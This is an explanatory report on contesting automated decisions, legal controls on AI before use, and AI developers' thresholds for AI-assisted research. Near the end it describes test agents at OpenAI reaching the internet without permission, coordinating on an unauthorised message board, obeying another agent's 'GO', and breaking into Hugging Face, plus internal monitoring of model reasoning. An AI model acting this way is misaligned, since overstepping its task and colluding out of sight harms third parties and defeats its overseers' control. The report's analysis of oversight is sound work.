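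That is a counterfactual explanation, which Huang and Grote and Freiesleben and colleagues consider weak grounds for a challenge. A company could therefore satisfy the court without telling the customer which recorded fact was wrong. To find the error, customers can also use their separate GDPR right to a copy of their personal data, which in Ruth's case might include the delivery record.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers a different set of decisions. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for companies, notes that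 this right applies even when a person made the final decision with the AI's help. But Article 86 does not give people a right to have the decision reversed, and refund decisions are not on the high-risk list.

It is unclear how far anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules for the listed uses to December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part.

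Article 22 has not been amended in 2026. The European Commission proposed a change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited except in limited cases. In March, EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027, and that negotiations between the two can start only after that.

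### How organisations push back

A right to contest doesn't guarantee a cooperative response. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI. The challengers fell into four groups: affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers and professional bodies, and regulators. Individuals usually acted after a personal loss. Public-interest groups challenged harms spread across many people, and workers sometimes objected before any harm had occurred.

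Organisations resisted in six main ways:

| Response | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity after it misled a passenger about fares | The passenger received compensation |
| Deny or play down the harm | An official at NEDA, a US eating-disorders charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | The charity later admitted the problem and shut the chatbot down |
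| Restrict the challenge | Clearview AI, a face recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a New York company | A court rejected the argument |
| Defend the algorithm | Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the UK's 2020 exam-grading system "robust" | The government withdrew it after protests |
| Keep the system secret | Idaho called its formula for Medicaid care budgets a trade secret | A 2017 settlement required a replacement, which was still incomplete in 2026 |
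| Concede a little and delay | Arkansas repaid people whose home care it had cut, but resisted an audit of the algorithm | The state abandoned the algorithm after lawsuits and a public outcry |

Many of these defences eventually failed, but the challengers had to spend time and money defeating them. Someone who has lost $120 would usually give up before then. The Idaho dispute has lasted fourteen years. The plaintiffs made progress when they stopped arguing about the hidden formula and argued instead that the state had given them no fair chance to contest the cuts. People can show that an appeals process is missing without understanding the algorithm, which is a good reason to demand a working process in its own right.

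Four disputes ended within a year, including those over the exam grades and NEDA's chatbot. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the organisation could easily switch to an alternative, such as teachers' grades in the UK government's case. Ruth's case also meets all three conditions, and the alternative there is for an employee to decide her claim instead of the agent. But with so little at stake, the shop faces little pressure unless many customers complain together.

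Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so their cases over-represent disputes that reached courts or newspapers. An organisation that corrected a mistake after one email would probably not appear. The study is therefore useful for anticipating how organisations resist challenges, but not for estimating how often they do.

### Too many appeals, false appeals and trade secrets

An agent can refuse claims faster than people can review them, and a shop might reasonably worry about the cost of appeals. After the agent has tightened the refund rule once, the shop refuses 140 claims a month, 95 of them valid and 45 fraudulent. If half of the wrongly refused customers and a fifth of the fraudsters appeal, the shop has about 57 appeals to review each month. At 15 minutes each, they take 14 hours and cost about $430 in wages.

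If the reviewers decide correctly, about 48 customers receive an average of $50 each, or $2,400. The appeals desk is clearly worthwhile if the customers' gains count. In the shop's accounts, though, wages and refunds are costs, so the shop has a financial reason to hide the appeal button. If only one wrongly refused customer in twenty appealed, the desk would handle far fewer cases and look more efficient, but about 90 people a month would not get the refunds they were owed.

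The shop can also reduce the work by grouping related appeals. If thirty involve the same driver, a reviewer can examine the driver's records once and reopen all thirty cases. Reviewing only the disputed refusals usually takes less work than checking every decision. Appeals don't replace the random review of refusals, because people who don't appeal may have been treated just as badly.

Some appeals will be dishonest. If reviewers wrongly accepted a third of the fraudsters' nine appeals, the shop would lose $150 a month at the average claim size, far less than it owes to honest customers. A single $4,000 claim would change that calculation, so a claim that large deserves a closer look. AI tools also make it easy to send thousands of plausible complaints. The shop could allow one appeal per claim number and reopen a case only for new evidence. It should also limit the what-if questions that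 Huang and Grote propose, because a fraudster with unlimited questions could learn which story the agent accepts.

The GDPR already lets companies refuse or charge for requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission's proposal would extend this to requests for personal data that a company considers abusive. The danger is that a company could call a request abusive because the customer plans to use the data in a dispute. Ruth couldn't have found the wrong door number without that data.

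Trade secrets are a weaker objection than they seem, because Ruth needs only the recorded facts about her own order, not the model's weights or the fraud threshold. Two of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe don't require access to the model. Where a dispute does depend on protected information, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling bars a blanket refusal and requires the company to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This protects the company's secrets from competitors, but it is slow and expensive for a dispute over a $120 coat. An independent reviewer with a duty of confidentiality could do this for small claims.

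### Objecting to a new objective before it takes effect

Suppose the shop's agent changes its objective from paying valid claims to paying out less. Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision-maker's own principles. This is useful in ordinary disputes because a company can't easily reject an argument based on its own rules. But under the new objective, refusing Ruth is correct by the shop's own standard. She would have to challenge the objective itself, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such disputes aside. Huang and Grote's definition doesn't help either, because it concerns decisions that somebody has already made.

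US government agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it, which lets people challenge a rule in advance. Abiri cites the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who warn that agencies can bypass this step when they change policy by updating a model. For consequential AI systems, Abiri would require public rulebooks, change logs and ways for affected people to contest the rules themselves.

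The shop's agent could propose a new rule, and someone could publish it in plain words two weeks before it takes effect. Objections would need to go to a person who has to answer them and can stop the change. The three-day emergency rule against a new kind of fraud could take effect without this notice, as long as the shop hears objections before making the rule permanent.

In the disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, campaigns against harms that hadn't happened yet tended to stall, especially when the campaigns threatened an organisation's core interests. Google employees' protests ended the company's work on the US military's Project Maven, but protests didn't succeed against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government that prevents Google from withdrawing its services. The power to reject a change therefore has to exist before anyone needs it. If the shop rents its agent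 from another company, the contract has to include that power.

The shop could make future harm more concrete by running the proposed rule on last month's claims. For the first tightening, this would identify 81 claims that the shop paid under the old rule and would refuse under the new one. An employee who checked 20 of them would find about 19 valid. An objector could then point to real customers and known amounts. Few customers would read the notice, since most don't expect to need a refund. A consumer organisation or the shop's customer service staff might therefore have to object for them.

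The right to object in advance matters most where people can't leave. Ruth can buy her next coat elsewhere, but someone who depends on a state agency for home care has no other provider. Abiri also warns that a company's own appeals process can help it apply its rules more fairly without justifying its power to set them. Abiri's main example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts.

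If an agent's objective shifts gradually through its notes, no one announces a change that people can object to. The shop would need to decide in advance what counts as a change, for example a rise in the share of claims refused. Under the first tightening, that share would go from about 6% to 14%. The shop could set a limit of 8% and, if the share exceeds it, suspend the agent's power to refuse claims until the shop has explained the increase and heard objections.

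## Which laws already require such controls before use?

The shop would set its 8% limit by choice, since no regulator inspects a refund agent before it starts work. Governments have demanded controls before use mainly for AI that could injure people, deprive them of a job or help attackers. Four regimes cover medical devices in the US, high-risk uses in the EU, autonomous weapons in the US military, and the most powerful models from US developers. Of these, only the medical rules both bind private companies and apply now. The EU's main requirements take effect in December 2027, the weapons policy binds only the Defense Department, and the framework for powerful models is officially voluntary.

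### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. Review before sale suits a pacemaker better than an AI model, which its manufacturer may want to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get a set of changes approved in advance. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025.

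As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain, a plan has three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists specific, limited changes that somebody can verify. It also covers how often they may happen, whether they are automatic, and whether they reach every device or only one hospital's.
- **The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks and the conditions for going back to the old version.
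- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

In one of the FDA's examples, retraining a patient monitor to reduce false alarms fits a plan. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of emergencies on a ward and sounds 40 false alarms a day. The plan allows retraining on new hospital data provided that false alarms fall and a test on patients whose data the developers never used shows, with 95% confidence, that the monitor catches at least 94% of emergencies.

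A year later, a retrained version raises 25 false alarms a day and catches 95% of the emergencies in the test. If the test contained 1,000 emergencies, the true rate could be as low as 93.9%, so the update fails. With 2,000 emergencies, the lower limit is 94.2% and the update passes. The plan has to fix the size of the test in advance, because a manufacturer that could keep adding patients until the model passed would eventually release some bad updates.

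After an update passes testing, the manufacturer records the change, gives the new version its own identifier, tells hospitals what is different and releases it without applying to the FDA again. The manufacturer must then monitor how the update performs.

Suppose the retrained model also warns of some emergencies half an hour early, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The test results may be excellent, but the FDA authorised a device that detects emergencies and has never considered what nurses would do with a prediction. The FDA gives adding a predictive claim as its example of a change that needs a new submission.

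In another pair of examples, the manufacturer of software that examines skin lesions may extend it to more smartphones under a plan if their cameras meet a minimum standard, but needs a new submission to offer it directly to patients. The model could be the same in both versions, as it could be when the shop's agent went from drafting refunds to paying them.

The FDA approves the plan once, and the manufacturer then decides whether each update has passed. This resembles Soni's release gates, except that an outside agency has agreed to the tests. The manufacturer has a reason to judge its updates honestly, because departing from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell.

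A series of approved updates could also add up to a large change. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the previous one, five updates could take the monitor from 95% to 90%. A fixed pass mark prevents this. The FDA has a related safeguard for when a company gets a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan, unless the FDA has since cleared a later version.

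The FDA's summary of its guidance doesn't give the number of devices with authorised plans. Outsiders could count them, because each device's public summary should describe its plan. A count of the updates that manufacturers released under these plans and later withdrew would be more useful, because it would show how often bad changes passed the tests.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and Annex I lists product laws covering goods such as lifts and toys. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its developer must build in several of the controls described in earlier sections.

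Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and notice when it has changed substantially. Other articles require developers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But Article 12 doesn't require a log to be tamper-evident, or its operator to give a hash to an outsider, so a company could comply and still be able to rewrite its logs without anyone noticing.

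Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch, which matters because people miss many dangerous actions when they approve actions one at a time.

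Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act contains the Act's only two-person rule, which covers remote biometric identification, for example matching faces on a station's cameras against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Article 12 also requires these systems' logs to identify the people who verified each match.

Checking "separately" keeps one checker from copying the other. But both would probably compare the same blurred image with the same photograph, so they could make the same mistake, like two refund approvers who read the same false record.

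The rule also has a large exception for police, migration, border and asylum uses where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the uses where a false match does the most harm.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after any substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after release, however, changes that the developer fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. For example, the developer of a hiring tool might specify that the tool will relearn each month how much weight to give qualifications, and that its accuracy and the gap between men's and women's selection rates will stay within stated limits. Monthly updates within those limits would not need a new assessment, but a version that began scoring video interviews probably would.

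The EU AI Act's rule on planned changes is close to the FDA's change control plan, but the approval is much weaker. For most uses in Annex III, the developer assesses its own system, so it both sets and approves the limits on later changes, and could make them wide enough to allow almost any change. Biometric systems need an outside assessor if the developer hasn't fully applied official technical standards, and for products such as lifts, the existing product rules determine who checks. Authorities can ask for the documents later, but by then the system may have been in use for years.

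None of these duties applies yet to a new high-risk system. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The amendments did not postpone Article 43, but the assessment it governs tests compliance with rules that they did postpone.

The European Commission's reason for the delay was that technical standards and other support should be ready before the rules start, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That is reasonable, since a developer can't easily show that its logging is adequate without an agreed standard. But until the rules start, companies can sell systems such as hiring tools without the controls.

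Orrick notes that the rules cover a system already on the market before the new date only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and stay outside the rules if it makes no substantial changes. That gives companies a reason to rush releases and put off improvements, which largely defeats the purpose of requiring controls before use.

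### Autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three officials in each of two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding (putting it into operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

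Before development, the reviewers mostly look at designs and plans. They verify that the design allows for human judgement, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended or else stop and request instructions, and that the military has plans for realistic tests. Before fielding, they look for results. Tests must have covered an enemy's likely countermeasures and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon off, and the military must have a way of noticing when conditions change.

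Many systems with a great deal of autonomy don't need these reviews:

| System | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area and picks its own targets | Yes |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | No |
| The same gun, if it can also select people as targets | Yes |
| A missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | No |
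| Software that ranks possible targets for an officer to select | No |
| An AI system that attacks enemy computers | No, the directive excludes cyber capabilities |

The exemption for missile defence makes sense, because a person couldn't approve each shot in time and the targets are objects rather than people. The treatment of targeting software is harder to justify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present definitions, a system avoids senior review if an officer clicks on the target, however little time the officer has to look. If officers approve targets the way Anthropic's testers approved commands, these definitions exempt weapons that are autonomous in practice.

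The approval rule also allows the reviews to be waived in cases of urgent military need. Any one of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver, so one request and one signature can replace six approvals. All of these people work for the same department, so they are less independent of one another than they might appear from the number of signatures.

A weapon system must be tested again after a change to how it operates, including one caused by machine learning (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It needs a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The service that wants the weapon first judges whether they do, and it can ask a working group for advice.

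Nobody outside the government can tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, confirmed that this was still true before the 2023 revision, in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The military may have been cautious, or its weapons may have fitted the exemptions. Since the revision, the department has declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons (DefenseScoop, 2023).

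The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon's directives website still has the 2023 version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it operating by October 2027. More weapons may therefore soon need review.

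According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by editing its own directive. The draft would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets and a central record of failures and near misses. It endorses the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive has never clearly defined, but makes it somewhat more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and end an attack.

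### Powerful models and the 30-day framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It deals with AI models that could be unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The process has four steps:

1. National security agencies develop a classified set of tests for these abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that they had 60 days to do it.
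2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model", as the law firm Pillsbury explains.
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

Every step in the order that involves the developer is formally voluntary. The order also bars any reading of it as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a passage quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all and called such oversight "government overreach".

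Two events that month made this hard to believe. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which was already publicly available. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the action forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration.

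Lawfare concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees and calls the framework voluntary in name only. The argument is that companies know what happened to Anthropic when they decide whether to cooperate. If a company could lose a product by refusing, it needs the government's agreement even if the order calls the framework voluntary.

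The case against this view is partly legal. A writer at Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing scheme without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop one. But that argument concerns a formal scheme. If a company gives in privately instead of suing, a court has no case to rule on. The Commerce Department's export-control action might not survive a challenge either. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds that export law fits the action awkwardly.

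Two events in one month also don't establish a licensing system. OpenAI's limited release is good evidence that the government influenced the terms. The action against Anthropic is less clear evidence, because it came after release and, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, followed a report of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) rather than a formal test. It shows that the government can withdraw a model, which is different from requiring permission to release one. Better evidence would come from a case where a developer refused access and released a covered model anyway. If the developer faced no consequences, the framework would be as voluntary as the order claims.

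Calling it a licence may also be too generous. An ordinary licensing system has published conditions, a decision that the applicant can read and usually a way to appeal. Here the tests are classified, and the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Developers carry much of the burden of a licence, but outsiders can't check what is being approved. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the procedure than for the tests, where a published list of dangerous abilities could help attackers and let developers train models to pass.

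The framework's text is secret, so outsiders also cannot tell whether it calls for another review when a model changes. The 30-day period comes before release, but a developer can update the model or give it new tools afterwards.

### What falls outside the rules

| | Medical devices | EU high-risk uses | Autonomous weapons | Powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Required beforehand** | Evidence of safety, and a plan if the manufacturer wants approval for later changes | Logging, human oversight, technical documents | Tests, trained operators, legal review | Nothing formally; up to 30 days' government access if the developer agrees |
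| **Who approves** | The FDA | Usually the developer | Three senior officials, twice | The NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| **When the system changes** | New submission if a significant change is outside the plan | New assessment if the change is substantial | New tests, and new review if the change is substantial | Unpublished |
| **Position in December 2026** | In force | From December 2027 or August 2028 | In force inside the Pentagon | Voluntary, with disputed pressure |

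The FDA's approach is the strongest of the four on changes, because someone other than the developer agrees the limits before the change is made. But it depends on knowing what the device is for. A patient monitor has a single purpose and a measurable error rate, whereas an office agent may both answer email and edit a database, so its developer could hardly list every change in advance. The developer could still write a plan for one kind of action. The shop's plan might let the agent adjust how it checks photographs of damaged parcels, provided that it refuses no more than 3% of valid claims in a test, and require fresh approval for any change to the 30-day return period.

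Most business agents have no such plan because none of the four regimes covers them. The rules apply to a device, a listed use, a weapon or a model, so giving an ordinary company's agent more authority doesn't by itself bring it under them. If the shop connects its agent to the payment system, it hasn't made a medical device or a weapon, and refunds aren't a high-risk use in the EU. The US government may have tested the model months earlier, but those tests covered its ability to attack computers, not whether it should be able to pay out $4,000. If the shop also used the agent to rank job applicants in the EU, the AI Act would cover the ranking from December 2027, but not the refunds.

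Coverage also depends more on particular dangers than on autonomy. The Pentagon's directive excludes cyber operations, although an AI system can carry those out quickly and with little supervision. The 30-day framework focuses on cyber abilities and may miss a model that is dangerous in another way. The July amendments to the AI Act narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only assists users or improves a product's performance generally stays outside the high-risk rules unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

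People affected by these systems have very little part in approving them. A patient has no say in the change control plan, and the Pentagon doesn't disclose which weapons it has reviewed. The EU's rights to an explanation and to contest a decision cover only some decisions, and apply only after they are made.

The four regimes also allow developers to use unreleased models in their own research, including to design the next model, without approval. At that stage, the main limits are those developers set for themselves.

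## What do AI companies require before AI helps to build its successors?

AI developers use unreleased models to help build the next ones by writing code, running experiments and grading results. This is currently the largest case of AI systems helping to improve AI. An agent that helps to design a new model can affect everyone who later uses it, many more people than an agent that edits one shop's refund rules. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. By that count, agents do three-quarters of the research work. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across the company's research teams.

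In recursive self-improvement, each model is better than the last at building the next one. OpenAI's figure doesn't show that its models are improving four times as fast, because it measures effort in days of work, and progress also depends on computing power and on which ideas the researchers test. But OpenAI is aiming for more automation, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with ways to keep people in the loop.

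Most AI work on successor models happens before the AI's public release, because a company can use a model internally as soon as training produces a usable version. A control that applies only at launch would therefore come after the model had worked on its successor, and some research models never go on sale. Internal use can also reveal problems that testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways when staff tried it, which led the company to pause access.

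### Where the thresholds are

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed in either of two cases:

- **Replacement:** its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** AI progress is running at twice its earlier pace, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seems likely to speed up further.

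If developers used to triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, their combined yearly gain was 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that pace, they would make two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace in the past.

Both comparisons have to show a doubling. If progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year and AI brought it back up to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace, but this wouldn't count because the pace would be no faster than before. Anthropic clarified this in July, reasoning that such a trend might well continue steadily instead of accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but AI could be responsible for half of a company's progress without crossing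 it, as long as the company still needed its researchers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also has two levels. A model reaches the first if it substantially accelerates AI progress, and the second if it can automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the cost of its staff.

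The same system could meet one company's definition but not another's. A model that could replace every researcher at four times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's upper one. An advance that used to take five months would take two and a half months at Anthropic's acceleration threshold and one month at OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic would therefore probably give a warning earlier, but it has promised less about what happens next.

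### Must the safeguards come first?

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Are safeguards a precondition?** | Only in certain competitive situations | Yes, before release at High and during development at Critical | A safety review comes before large-scale internal use |
| **Who decides?** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's own governance bodies |
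| **Must outsiders check?** | Yes, if the model crosses the threshold and the public report leaves out important information | No, though a pilot began in November 2026 | No, Google consults them when it thinks fit |

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026 it replaced this rule with plans for itself and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

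Anthropic's plans for automated research include ambitious security projects and systematic tests of how its models behave. The company also wants to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious conduct by people or models. Some of these safeguards could be very valuable, but Anthropic describes its published safety goals as targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

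In its policy, Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the threshold and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic can't match them. In a close race against a careless rival, the policy allows Anthropic to pause but doesn't require it to. A binding promise would probably be hardest to keep, and most useful to outsiders, in that situation.

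Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. A precondition gives outsiders little assurance if the company can remove it as its models approach the threshold. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid the threshold, and the company published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway.

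OpenAI has kept its precondition, but *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the same revision stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and added research into whether models can hide their abilities or resist shutdown.

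The safeguards are also vague. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework never defines which measures would be good enough at the Critical level. A company has a great deal of discretion when it must install adequate safeguards but also decides what "adequate" means.

### Who checks the decision?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

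Outside review can come too late to influence the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic also has 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and the model could do research on its successor during that time.

Some of these checks have become stronger. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an external review and approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Employees can report violations anonymously. In July, however, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to its unredacted risk reports. It now guarantees access to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

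OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards to senior management. A committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation oversees the process. Outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological risks, cyber risks and the ability to hide what it can do, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found no outside organisation that had evaluated it for self-improvement.

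That gap may be narrowing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These assessors could find serious weaknesses, but examining safeguards does not by itself give them the power to decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

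### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face showed how OpenAI's internal controls worked in practice. The company had authorised tests of how well its models could exploit flaws in software supplied for the tests. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests had fewer safeguards than its products so that the company could measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had authorised the agents to contact one another or to attack another company's systems.

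The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a review before public release would not have covered it. CyberScoop reported that only a small number of staff used it.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
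| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had compromised an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Testing resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Fortune (2026) reported that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

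The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. People could intervene before the incident, but the June decision shows that an alert could lead to an investigation without stopping the agents.

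OpenAI also had programs that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

The incident exposed a weakness in any policy that uses test results to trigger safeguards. OpenAI was running these tests partly to find out what protections the models would need, so the protections during testing could not depend on the results. A company needs to assume that an untested model may be dangerous and contain it accordingly.

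One agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking a real company was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### What the records showed

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed much of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files.

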